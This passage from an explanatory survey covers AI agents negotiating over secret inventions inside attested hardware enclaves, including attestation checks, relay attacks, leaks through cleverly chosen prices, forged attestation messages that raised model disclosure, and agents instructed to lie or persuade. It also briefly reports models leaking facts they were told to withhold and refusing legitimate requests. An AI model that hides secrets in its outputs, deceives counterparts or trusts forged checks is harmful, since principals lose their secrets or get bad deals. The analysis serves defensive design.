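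Half of all errors are negative, so half of all deals fail, no matter how small the errors are. A lower acceptance threshold would save some of these deals, but the investor could exploit it by telling its agent to bid low.

In the worst case the paper considers, errors range up to 2θ in either direction, which is 140 in this example. The investor's average gain, as a fraction of the best invention's value, is then

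(6 − 11θ)/24

This is positive only if θ is below 6/11. Since θ = (1 + α)/2, α has to be below 1/11, so the inventor could realise less than about 9 percent of the invention's value without a deal. With θ = 0.7, the investor would lose about 7 per negotiation on average and should not negotiate. Even if the inventor could make almost nothing without a deal, the investor would gain only about 2, compared with 25 if its agent made no mistakes.

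Stephenson and colleagues call the arrangement surprisingly robust, which is fair only for smaller errors or for inventors with poor alternatives. They calculate that with θ = 0.6, the investor comes out ahead as long as errors stay within 60 in either direction, or within 40 without a budget cap. For θ = 0.7, the limits are 36 with the cap and 30 without it. The cap helps, but when the inventor's share is large, an investor whose agent regularly misjudges inventions by half their value still won't come out ahead.

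The investor can also tell its agent to aim a little high. If errors never exceed 5, an agent that aims 5 above the right price never offers too little. With θ = 0.7, this raises the investor's average gain from about 6 to about 10, compared with 15 for a perfect agent. For the widest errors, the paper's calculation shows that aiming slightly high does not help, because it would require θ to be below 1/2, which never happens in this model.

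Mistakes by the inventor's agent matter less in the model, because the agent can only disclose too little. If it discloses only 80 of the 100, the inventor receives 56 and keeps the rest, worth 8, for a total of 64, which is still much more than 40.

### Leaving out the awkward facts

An inventor's agent can make an invention look better by leaving something out. The model rules this out by assuming that showing less always lowers the price. It also assumes that the investor's errors average zero, and that the investor can correct any regular tendency to overpay by telling its agent to bid less. That correction is difficult to make if the inventor chooses what to show and the investor never learns what was missing.

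In the marketplace built by Rahaman and colleagues, when GPT-4 could read passages before buying, it bought only the passage that answered its question 17 percentage points more often than when it saw just titles. But even after reading two rewordings of the same passage at different prices, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 sometimes bought the more expensive one or both. Current models are far more capable, but however well an agent reads, it can judge only what the seller shows it.

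Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show that a seller can profit by leaving out context. In their example, a buyer wants to forecast an event that has a 10 percent chance of happening. The seller knows a fact that raises the estimate to 40 percent, and context that lowers it to 20 percent. They measure the value of information by how much it improves the logarithm of the forecast. If the event happens, a seller paid by this measure earns twice as much for the fact alone (log 4) as for the fact with its context (log 2). An inventor might similarly show a battery's best test and omit the one where it caught fire.

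Their remedy, recursive inspection, lets the buyer's agent buy information about the information on offer, such as a fact-checker's comment, before deciding. It can then buy information about the comment, and so on to a fixed depth. The agent has to remember what it bought during these checks. In one example, an agent chooses between rice, raw legumes and boiled legumes. It learns that legumes are toxic and, while checking that claim, that boiling removes the toxins. If it discards the second fact after using it to judge the first, it settles for rice, although boiled legumes are healthier. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that an agent that doesn't yet know what it will be offered would prefer their procedure to any other in which decisions depend only on purchased information.

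Conditional disclosure is well suited to using a specialist agent. The investor could bring one into the same enclave to look for missing tests, and the enclave would delete the specialist's notes along with everything else if the deal failed. But the specialist would have to know which tests an honest inventor should have, and it couldn't call the laboratory without sending information out of the enclave.

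### One neutral model instead of two agents

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a single model as the trusted intermediary. The parties agree on the model, its prompt, and what it may receive and output. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company endangers its customers by storing their data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer only "YES" or "NO".

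The arrangement works only if the model keeps nothing from one use to the next, the system controls where information can flow, and the model is capable and trustworthy enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues suggest running the model in an enclave for now, but would eventually like purpose-built hardware, such as a chip with a fixed model that physically cannot store what it reads.

An agreed prompt closes a loophole in the version with two agents. Suppose the investor secretly tells its agent to refuse every battery that doesn't contain lithium and to offer a good price for any that does. If no deal follows, the investor has learned, without paying, that the battery probably doesn't contain lithium. It could then return with a different condition each time, like the seller who searched for the house buyer's limit. An inventor who can read the prompt would spot such a condition. The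 investor can still hide its budget by submitting it separately as a number. A cap on repeated runs would also help.

Somebody has to write the neutral model's question in advance. This is still less restrictive than a zero-knowledge proof, because the question can be as broad as "Is this battery worth developing, considering everything in the file?" The neutral model also doesn't bargain for either side or pursue one investor's particular concerns. It may be the better choice for a first screening, while the two agents are more useful once both sides are serious and the price depends on details.

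Restricting the output also helps protect secrets. Duddu and He's system puts this idea into practice with free-text answers. In tests, attackers who wrote questions to extract protected details succeeded up to 100 percent of the time when the model lacked the special training and output monitor described earlier, and about 5 percent of the time or less when it had both. The real rates could be higher, since the tests counted only sensitive details that an automatic detector had marked beforehand. A one-word answer can reveal much less, and the NDAI enclave releases no text after a failed negotiation.

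The model's verdict can still be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model by today's standards, to check whether colourings of 1,000 random networks gave neighbouring points different colours. It recognised only 14 percent of the correct colourings, though 83 percent of the colourings it approved were correct. It did better when asked to write a program to do the check. Inventions often include claims that a program can test, such as an algorithm's speed, and the model should leave those to ordinary code.

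Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones, since nobody can prove that a model will interpret a prompt as both sides intended. Choosing a model with public weights makes it easier to verify which model is running, but also lets a dishonest inventor test wordings of the pitch on a private copy until one reliably produces a "YES".

### Forgetting as a commitment

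Game theorists usually assume that players never forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that this assumption seems even more natural for AI agents than for people, but argues that designers often have reasons to make an agent forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a system that deletes everything it knows about patients deemed unsuitable.

Schlegel and Sun treat forgetting as a move a player can choose. They imagine a pill that permanently erases selected memories, and they assume the other players can see who takes it. Attestation similarly lets players check that a program will delete a secret.

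One example is a defector selling a list of spies. The buyer puts the money in escrow before reading the list. If the buyer likes the list, the seller gets the money. If not, the buyer takes a pill to forget the list and gets the money back. Unlike in NDAI, the parties fix the price before the inspection, so the agent only has to decide yes or no and can't overpay by more than that price. Fixing the price first suits goods with a standard price, such as a market report. For a one-off invention, a price set before anyone has seen it will often be too high or too low, and worthwhile deals will fail.

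Forgetting can also benefit the player who forgets. Schlegel and Sun describe a shopkeeper who sees the same customer on two days. The customer values one item a day at the same amount on both days, and the shopkeeper knows only that this amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day would double the price for a customer who bought. Customers anticipate this, and many hold back. In equilibrium, the first day's price is 0.3, and only customers who value the item at 0.6 or more buy it. The next day they pay 0.6, while the others can still buy at 0.3. The shopkeeper's average revenue is

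0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

A shopkeeper who forgets charges 0.5 on both days. Half the customers buy each day, because revealing that they can afford the price doesn't hurt them later, and revenue rises to 0.5.

Similarly, a supplier that negotiates with the same manufacturer every year might get better offers this year if its agent could prove that it would forget them before next year's talks. The supplier would also have to keep its staff from seeing the offers, because they could summarize them for next year's agent.

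### What deletion cannot undo

After the enclave deletes its contents, the principals still know whether they reached a deal. Suppose the investor gives its agent a budget of 50 and the negotiation fails. If the investor knows that θ is 0.7 and that the agents rarely make mistakes, it can infer that the price was above 50 and the invention is worth more than about 71. If it tries again with 60 and fails, it can infer that the invention is worth more than about 86, still without paying anything. Knowing that somebody has a valuable solution may be enough to start a rival effort, as with the Manhattan Project.

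After a deal, the price can reveal a secret even if every agent has forgotten it, as the midpoint price did in the house sale. The length of a negotiation can also reveal information. Ending without a deal after ten seconds suggests an obvious flaw, while ending after an hour suggests that the price was the problem. Duddu and He dealt with a similar leak by making their models produce the same number of tokens for every question, however long the real answer was. The result of a negotiation could likewise be released only at a fixed time.

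The fact that the parties met can also reveal information. Schlegel and Sun mention a homeowner who hears that an oil company wants to buy the house and concludes that there must be oil underneath. They hope that negotiators that forget could explore such purchases without alerting the market. This would require the homeowner's agent to take part without telling the homeowner who had made the inquiry, which few homeowners would agree to.

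Deletion also destroys the evidence of mistakes. If the investor's agent turns down a valuable invention, nobody on the investor's side can review the decision. Bottazzi and Park faced this problem when they considered testing agents in a real enclave, because researchers couldn't see how much the inventor's agent had disclosed. A principal can't learn from the deals its agent rejected, though it can test the agent on old inventions beforehand.

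If the deal succeeds, the enclave hands over the invention, and the hardware can no longer stop the investor from copying the design, building a competing product or selling the secret to someone else. The inventor also has a copy and could sell it again. Schlegel and Sun's buyer guards against resale by making the seller take the pill too, but a human inventor can't forget the invention on request. Both sides still need a contract that specifies who may use the invention and for what.

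*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) contrasts non-disclosure agreements, which limit who sees the information, with patents, which the owner can enforce against everyone, including anyone who independently invents the same thing. An NDA binds only the people who sign it, so it gives the inventor no claim against an independent rival, and neither does an enclave. An inventor who expects others to find the same solution soon may therefore need a patent anyway, and can use the enclave for the parts that the patent doesn't disclose.

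For software and data, the hardware can sometimes enforce limits after the sale. Schlegel and Sun point to one-time programs, which run exactly once and then delete their secrets. A buyer could pay for a hundred runs of a secret forecasting model without receiving the model, though the outputs would still reveal something about how it works. The approach doesn't extend to a chemical process, because whoever makes the product has to know the temperature and the ingredients.

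## Building the enclave and checking that it is genuine

An enclave protects a secret only if it runs the program that both sides agreed on. Suppose a battery inventor and an investor want their agents to negotiate on a cloud company's server. They don't trust each other, and neither trusts the cloud company, which is the host. Before the inventor sends the design, they can go through this procedure:

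1. Agree on the program and build it so that each side can calculate its fingerprint.
2. Have the host start it in a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU, the type of chip that runs large language models.
3. Get attestations from the main processor and the GPU, and compare them with the expected fingerprints.
4. Confirm that the attested machine is the one at the other end of the encrypted connection.
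5. Send the secrets.
6. Release the agreed output and destroy the keys.

Neither side sends a secret before step 5, so a failed check costs them only time.

### Building a program that both sides can check

The program should include everything that will handle the secret: the operating system, the language model, the software that runs the model, and the code that controls what may leave the enclave. It should not include private instructions, such as the investor's budget, which the parties send in step 5.

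The processor identifies software by its measurement. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce enclave software, defines this as a hash of the enclave's initial code and data. Changing a single byte changes the measurement. The measurement alone doesn't show which program it belongs to, so each side has to read the source code, compile it and calculate the measurement.

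This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often differ because they record the time or download the newest version of a library. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) avoids this by specifying every component by its hash and using tools that always give the same result. According to the paper, the process for building Amazon's Nitro enclaves is generally not reproducible. Even with a reproducible build, most users lack the expertise to audit the code and derive the measurement, as *They don't care about this* points out. An inventor would probably have to hire a security firm or use a public program that others had already audited.

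A side that won't show its source code, such as an investor with its own valuation software, can compile it inside a separate enclave. In *Kettle* (2026), the build machine is reproducible and its measurement is public, so the investor can check the machine before sending the code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a similar build, which ends with a signed certificate that source code with a particular hash produced a program with a particular measurement. The inventor still doesn't know whether the code is harmless, so an auditor whom the inventor trusts would have to examine source code with the same hash.

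If each side insists on its own enclave, each program has to recognise the other's measurement. The developers can't write both measurements into the code, because adding the second program's measurement to the first program changes the first program's measurement, which the second program must contain. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* avoids this circular dependency by having each program reconstruct the other's source code, build it and calculate its measurement at run time.

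### Starting the machine

Some enclaves protect a single process, and developers may have to adapt their software to run in one. A confidential virtual machine protects a whole operating system, so ordinary AI software can run in it largely unchanged. When Intel's version (TDX) is used with recent NVIDIA GPUs, the hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory and the traffic to and between the GPUs.

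The host starts the machine, so at this point the parties have to trust that it started the right program. The setup may also give administrators access. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud software, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. Their design gives decryption keys only to an application that has passed attestation, and it disables the functions that copy memory to a file. For a single negotiation, the parties can also leave remote access out of the agreed program, and the measurement will change if the host adds it back.

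### Attesting the processor and the GPU

Each side sends the machine a fresh random number, which must appear in the report so that the host can't reuse an old report. On Intel hardware, the processor reports the machine's measurements, and a special Intel enclave signs them with a key that Intel has certified. The parties check the signature and compare the measurements with their own. AMD's report contains one measurement. Intel's has five, four of which can change while the machine runs, so the parties have to agree on what value each should have.

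The GPU needs a separate attestation, which Schambach and colleagues describe. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a report signed with a key that it created at start-up. A permanent key built into the chip certifies that key. The software checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for the driver and firmware. If these match the report, the GPU is genuine and runs software that NVIDIA has approved. The parties rely on NVIDIA's measurements because they haven't calculated their own.

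The main processor's and GPU's attestations must come from the same machine, or the host could present a report from a GPU in another server. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) handles this by including the GPU's attestation in the data that the main processor's report covers.

Report formats differ between chip makers and between cloud services, so a company that negotiates on many hosts needs checking code for each format. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) attaches the checking code to the report. The verifier runs this code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of its system, and includes the code's hash in the result. One verifier can then handle both AMD and Intel reports. One TrustMee component also lists the commands that the machine's policy permits, which could reveal a way for an administrator to get in. A dishonest host could attach code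 that approves everything, so the parties should accept only code whose hash or signer they already trust. They also have to trust that this code checks the report correctly.

### What matching measurements leave open

Matching measurements show that genuine hardware started the agreed software, but that software may have flaws. GitLab Advisory Database's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes such a flaw in Contrast, a product for running cloud software in confidential virtual machines. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that can contain small programs, which the operating system runs. A malicious host could use such a table to run its own code inside the protected machine without breaking the hardware's isolation.

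The agreed program could also leak the secret by another route, such as a log file or a connection to an outside service. The parties can check the source code for these routes, but blocking every connection except those to the two principals is safer. Some leaks would remain. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) warn in *C8s* that an observer may learn secrets from the timing of operations or patterns of memory access, and that a user may extract them by asking the application many questions.

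Attestation also doesn't show where the machine is, and someone with physical access to it may be able to read its memory or forge the attestation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds proof of which organisation the machine belongs to. The inventor could then insist on a machine owned by a company that guards its data centres well, but would have to trust that company.

### Connecting the attestation to the right machine

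A valid attestation shows that the right enclave exists somewhere, but the inventor could still be connected to a different computer. In a relay attack, an attacker intercepts the connection and forwards the inventor's random number to the real enclave. The enclave returns a valid report, which the attacker passes back. The inventor then encrypts the design with a key that the attacker holds. The attacker can read the design and forward it to the enclave, so the negotiation continues normally and nobody notices.

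To prevent it, the report must include something specific to the connection. Most secure connections use TLS, the protocol that protects websites. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on fresh encryption keys and the server proves its identity with a longer-lasting key. Many attested systems produce their report during this handshake.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection at that stage. Four used a single item:

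- the random number that the client sends as part of TLS;
- a separate random number for the attestation;
- a value that both computers derive from the client's first message;
- the server's public key.

The other three versions combined these items. The researchers modelled each version in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol, and found that none of the seven prevented relay attacks. The security conference ESORICS accepted the work for 2026.

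Tying the report to the enclave's public key, which looks like the safest choice, fails if anyone else gets the matching private key. Operators sometimes supply that key from outside, and software bugs can leak it. An attacker who has it can open a new connection with the inventor, sign the handshake and present the enclave's genuine report, because the report is tied to the key and not to a particular connection. Adding a random number doesn't help, because the attacker can forward that too.

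The vulnerable systems include Cocos AI, Contrast, a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry group), and one listed as "Meta's AI". In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identified the last as Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. Sardar (2026) notes in slides that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the weakness, but had not used formal methods such as ProVerif.

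The vulnerability has an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10. To attack a system that ties the report to the server's key, an attacker must obtain the private key and control the network path. A malicious host already controls the path. An enclave that creates its own key and never exports it is much harder to attack, but the key could still be predictable if it is generated from poor random numbers. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AMD processors that could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success.

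They propose attesting after the handshake. By then, the two computers share a secret unique to their connection, and the enclave can put a value derived from it in the report. A relay attacker has separate connections to the inventor and the enclave, each with a different secret, so the value in the report doesn't match the inventor's connection. The Consortium archived its vulnerable version in July 2026, and in September another developer, Privasys, moved to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable in their September analysis.

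Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, offer an alternative that works with existing applications. The server creates a temporary key pair for each connection. A monitor inside the enclave puts a hash of the public key in the report, and the client's computer sends no private data until it has checked the report. An attacker can forward the public key but can't decrypt anything without the private key. Sardar and colleagues argue that preventing relays requires a shared secret, but this method uses only a public value. It should still work if the monitor never attests to a key created outside the enclave, though the security proof by Gu and colleagues assumes this condition without proving it.

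The client also has to check the value correctly. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed a flaw with a severity of 9.1: its software could accept AMD reports in which the field for this value was empty or missing.

### Sending the secrets and shutting down

Once all the checks pass, the inventor sends the design and the investor sends its agent's budget and instructions. Ordinary code should decide whether the checks have passed, because language models don't always respond sensibly to an attestation.

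The program should keep the secrets only in memory. If it saved them to disk, the host might restore an old copy and run the negotiation again. A restarted enclave is then empty, and the inventor has to resend the design, which lets the inventor limit the number of runs.

The host can't read the enclave's memory, but it can turn the machine off or block its messages. If the host were working with the investor, it could let the design through and block the payment, so the program should wait for confirmation of payment before it releases the design. The investor then risks paying and receiving nothing, and needs a contract or an escrow service to get the money back.

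After releasing the output, the program destroys its keys and exits. The host may have saved images of the machine's memory, but it cannot read them because the hardware encrypted them with keys that the host never had. The parties receive no direct proof that the program destroyed its keys. They infer it from the attestation, which identified a program written to do so.

### When the model runs somewhere else

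This procedure assumes that the language model runs inside the enclave, but many agents send their prompts to a model provider's servers. To judge the battery, such an agent would have to send the design to the provider, which would process it in readable form. The attestation would still be valid, because the enclave would be running the agreed program, including the line that sends the design out. Deleting the enclave's copy would not delete any copy the provider kept.

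The provider can solve this by running its model in an enclave too. The negotiating program then checks the provider's attestation before sending anything. Gu and colleagues describe two services, Alibaba Cloud's confidential model service and Apple's Private Cloud Compute, that attest their machines to customers. Both tie the attestation to a key they renew periodically, so a stolen key would remain useful until the next renewal.

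Closed models are harder to use because their owners don't want anyone to copy the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Asad and colleagues propose that the owner encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to an attested enclave. The model could then examine the battery design on a server that neither the owner nor the inventor controls, and the host couldn't read the weights or the design. This requires the owner's cooperation, and the inventor and investor still can't inspect the model. They can compare its hash with the one from an earlier negotiation, but they can't tell from the hash whether the model's training favours investors.

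They can learn more through property attestation. In the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, an enclave performs an operation, such as a benchmark test, on a hidden model and signs a record of the model's hash and the result. The inventor could learn how well the model scored on a chemistry test without seeing its weights. The system can also attest how a developer fine-tuned a model, or that a particular model produced a particular conversation. On an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, it added less than 11 percent overhead to common operations. The record shows the model's score, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that the test doesn't measure.

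If the provider offers no attested service, the parties can either trust it under an ordinary confidentiality contract, which brings back the problems of an NDA, or use a model with public weights, which both sides can download, hash and test.

### Secrets hidden in contract terms

A dishonest agent can leak a secret through the agreed output, even if the enclave works perfectly. Suppose the investor tells its agent beforehand to set the last three digits of any price to the temperature at which the inventor bakes the electrode. The inventor then shows the agent both the battery's chemistry and the design of its casing. The agent buys only the casing, for $12,008.47, so the investor learns that the temperature is 847 °C. The inventor's agent has little reason to object to a difference of a few dollars.

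The most information an output can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A price in cents up to $1 million has 100 million possible values, or about 26.6 bits, which is enough for any eight-digit number. Other terms provide more room:

| Term | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Price up to $1 million, in cents | 100,000,000 | 26.6 |
| Same price in steps of $1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
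| Same price in steps of $10,000 | 100 | 6.6 |
| Delivery date within a year | 365 | 8.5 |
| Order of ten clauses | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Finishing time within an hour, to the second | 3,600 | 11.8 |

A paragraph of free text could hold far more than any of these. The agents should therefore fill in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary code should round the price, put the clauses in a standard order and release the result at a fixed time.

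Rounding the price also makes it expensive to hide a message in it. Changing the cents costs almost nothing, but when prices move in steps of $10,000, each step towards a coded number costs one side $10,000, and that side's agent may refuse. Rounding to the nearest step shifts the price by at most $5,000, less than 1 percent of a $700,000 deal. A $12,000 purchase would need smaller steps.

Several deals can together reveal a longer secret. Five deals priced to the cent could reveal a 128-bit encryption key, while it would take twenty deals priced in steps of $10,000. The limit on repeated negotiations should therefore count successful negotiations as well as failed ones.

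### How much speed the protection costs

Running a model in confidential mode can reduce its speed by almost nothing or by more than a third, depending mainly on the software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server with and without protection, using Intel TDX and up to eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential computing software and benefits if the measured slowdown is small, but they also report the large slowdowns.

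| Model | GPUs | Simultaneous requests | Tokens in / out | Output speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | about 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 / 256 | 14% |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 8 | 32 | about 4,000 / 256 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8 | 32 | about 32,000 / 256 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion), modified software | 1 | 1 to 32 | 1,024 / 256 | under 1% |
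| Qwen3 (8 billion), standard software | 1 | 16 to 64 | not stated | 34–39% |

The standard software was slow because the GPU had to wait while each new token travelled to the main processor. Without protection, the GPU works on the next token during that time. A software change lets the protected GPU do the same, but it was not yet standard when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them takes additional time, mostly while the model processes the prompt, so the added time per token is smaller for longer answers.

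Schambach and colleagues found larger slowdowns on an older GPU, the H200. Confidential mode increased the time between tokens by 35 to 74 percent when they ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with prompts and answers of 128 tokens.

A negotiation over an invention involves long documents and few simultaneous requests. With one request at a time, MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable loss on eight GPUs. With 32 requests of about 32,000 tokens each and short answers, it lost 14.5 percent on four GPUs, although some of the test's settings increased the loss. Even a 74 percent delay would stretch ten minutes of writing to only about 17.

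A new enclave also has to load the model. In one test, data moved from the main processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 without it. At those speeds, a 100-gigabyte model would take about half a minute to load instead of two seconds. Starting the virtual machine and completing the attestations would add to the wait before each negotiation, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long these steps take.

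## How language-model agents behave when told they are protected

Inside a genuine enclave, the inventor's best strategy is to show the whole battery design. The inventor's agent has to carry out this strategy, but it can't inspect the machine it runs on. A language model works the same way inside an enclave as outside one, so its only information about its protection comes from its prompt or from a tool it calls.

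Bottazzi and Park found this problem while trying to measure how much enclaves would help negotiators. They first built an app that matched people's private profiles, but the profiles varied too much to score consistently. They switched to Diplomacy, a board game in which up to seven players make and break alliances. Language models played one version with ordinary negotiation and another in which their talks stayed secret unless they ended in a formal pact. When their talks were protected, the models exchanged fewer messages, played more selfishly, and formed fewer and weaker alliances, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more and stronger ones.

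Bottazzi and Park give no figures for this trial, so the difference could be small or due to chance. They suspected that the players did not realise they were protected. Another possible explanation is that alliances in Diplomacy grow out of many inconclusive conversations, so players who forgot every talk that ended without a pact had less to build on.

### Ten models and a simulated attestation

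Bottazzi and Park tested their suspicion with a simpler experiment, in which an investor's agent asks for the full technical details of an invention and the inventor's agent writes one reply. They ran each combination of 10 models, 10 inventions and 4 conditions 5 times, for a total of 2,000 runs. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared each reply with a list of the invention's secret details and scored the disclosure from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

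Every agent read a prompt that summarized the NDAI theory, including the argument that an enclave makes disclosure safe and a warning that real enclaves are imperfect. In the first condition, agents also read that they were not in an enclave and that their messages might leak. In the second, they read that they were in an enclave. In the other two, they read the same claim and had to call a tool that checked the attestation, which passed in one condition and failed in the other.

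| Model | No enclave | Enclave claimed | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
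| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| **All ten** | **0.303** | **0.445** | **0.468** | **0.091** |

The NDAI theory predicts a disclosure score of 0 without an enclave and 1 with a secure one. The agents' average score rose only from 0.303 to 0.445 when they were told in the prompt that an enclave was in place, and a passing check added another 0.023. A failing check reduced disclosure in all ten models.

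The average effect of a passing check was small because some models disclosed more and others less. Compared with the bare claim, a passing check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure by 0.403 and lowered GPT-4o's by 0.531. Average disclosure rose from 0.38 to 0.56 among the seven models that disclosed more, and fell from 0.59 to 0.25 among the other three. After a passing check, at least half of the replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed nothing. These older models may simply have handled the tool call badly. GPT-5.2 came closest to full disclosure when the check passed, but gave away more than two-fifths of the secret details when it failed.

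No enclave existed in any of the runs and the tool's results were invented, so an agent that disclosed more after a passing check was trusting a false statement. Claude Opus 4.6's caution might be good judgement, since the tool returned only a few lines of text to show that the check had passed.

Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of belief. An agent that believes it is protected might still save details for a later message, and the experiment ended after one reply. Agents were instructed to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak, and the instruction to run a check may have drawn their attention to that risk. The only judge of the replies was one of the ten models tested. Several models in the table have since been replaced by newer ones, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, so the individual scores are out of date. The variation between models is still a good reason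 for a principal to test the one they plan to use.

### Letting ordinary code check the attestation

A program can check the evidence, so the model does not have to judge it. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the verifier needs to establish that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, that the measurement matches a trusted reference, and that the random number is fresh. Each check has a definite answer, and the program will give the same answer every time.

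The Linux Foundation describes systems that supply secrets to an agent only after such a check succeeds. If the check fails, the agent has nothing to disclose, and GPT-5.2's figure of 0.437 would fall to zero.

Once the check has passed, the inventor can tell their agent to answer every technical question. Bottazzi and Park didn't test this, because they let the agents decide how much to disclose. A direct instruction would probably help, but Li and Shi found that some agents leaked facts they were told to withhold and others refused legitimate requests. It is more reliable to have the enclave program copy the design file into the prompt of the investor's agent. The inventor's agent then only has to explain the design and bargain over the price.

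This works for a planned negotiation, but a company's assistant may have already read the design when it meets an investor's agent online. Code can no longer keep the design from the assistant, so it has to control what the assistant sends. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes an attested wrapper, a program that handles all of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The wrapper is meant to prove that a safety filter ran, but a similar one could block every message to the investor's agent until the attestation check passes. Blocking only the messages that contain secrets would be harder, because the wrapper would have to recognise a paraphrase of the design.

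### When someone lies about the check

Bottazzi and Park's experiment in effect tested what happens when the host gives the inventor's agent a forged message saying that the attestation is valid. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.184 to 0.640. Better reasoning would not solve the problem, because a forged result can match a genuine one word for word.

The forgery does no harm if the inventor's computer runs the check and sends the design only after the check passes, but the check is worthless if the inventor lets the host run it and report the result. Whether the agent believes the message matters less than who controls the checking code and when the secret leaves the inventor's computer.

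The code that checks the attestation can also be wrong, whether because it has a bug like the one in Cocos AI or because it fails to detect a relay attack. An agent instructed to disclose everything would then do so. A suspicious model might limit the damage. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, would have disclosed only a quarter of the details after a false pass. But it would be just as guarded in a genuine enclave, where withholding three-quarters of the invention could ruin the deal. Requiring a pass from two independently written checking programs would be a better safeguard against bugs, though both could miss a weakness in the attestation protocol itself.

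### Persuasion inside the enclave

An agent can pass attestation and still be dishonest. The investor sends its agent private instructions after the check, and can tell it to lie about rival offers or press for a quick sale. The enclave stops the investor from taking the design without a deal, but the investor's agent can still talk the inventor's agent into a bad deal, which then becomes binding. In the version Bottazzi and Park describe, the principals receive the final agreement but no transcript, so the inventor might never find out why the price was so low.

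How easily an agent gives in seems to depend mainly on the agent itself. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 games among fifteen agents. One agent asked for money for a cause, and the other held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible. Which agent held the money explained 47 percent of the variation in how much it gave away, while which agent asked explained 2 percent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 percent. Appeals for one person and appeals for a group produced different messages but raised about the same amounts.

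Most games ended near one extreme, with the holder giving nothing in 47 percent and everything in 11 percent. Holders went on to lose everything in 4 percent of games when their first concession was $5 or less, and in 95 percent when it was above $50. Holders that usually refused the opening request lost little overall. A principal can therefore learn a lot about an agent's resistance from how it answers a few opening requests.

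Training can weaken or strengthen this resistance. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant persuades someone. The share it gave away as a holder rose from 12 to 84 percent. An inventor who trains an agent to pitch inventions might therefore unintentionally make it easy to exploit. Another small model's losses fell from 95 to 1 percent after it was trained to imitate two holders that never lost.

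Unlike a real negotiation, the game forbade threats and deception, so it measures resistance to pleading more than to lies. The holder also got nothing in return for the money, so refusing was always the best choice, whereas an investor's agent that refused every request would miss every good invention.

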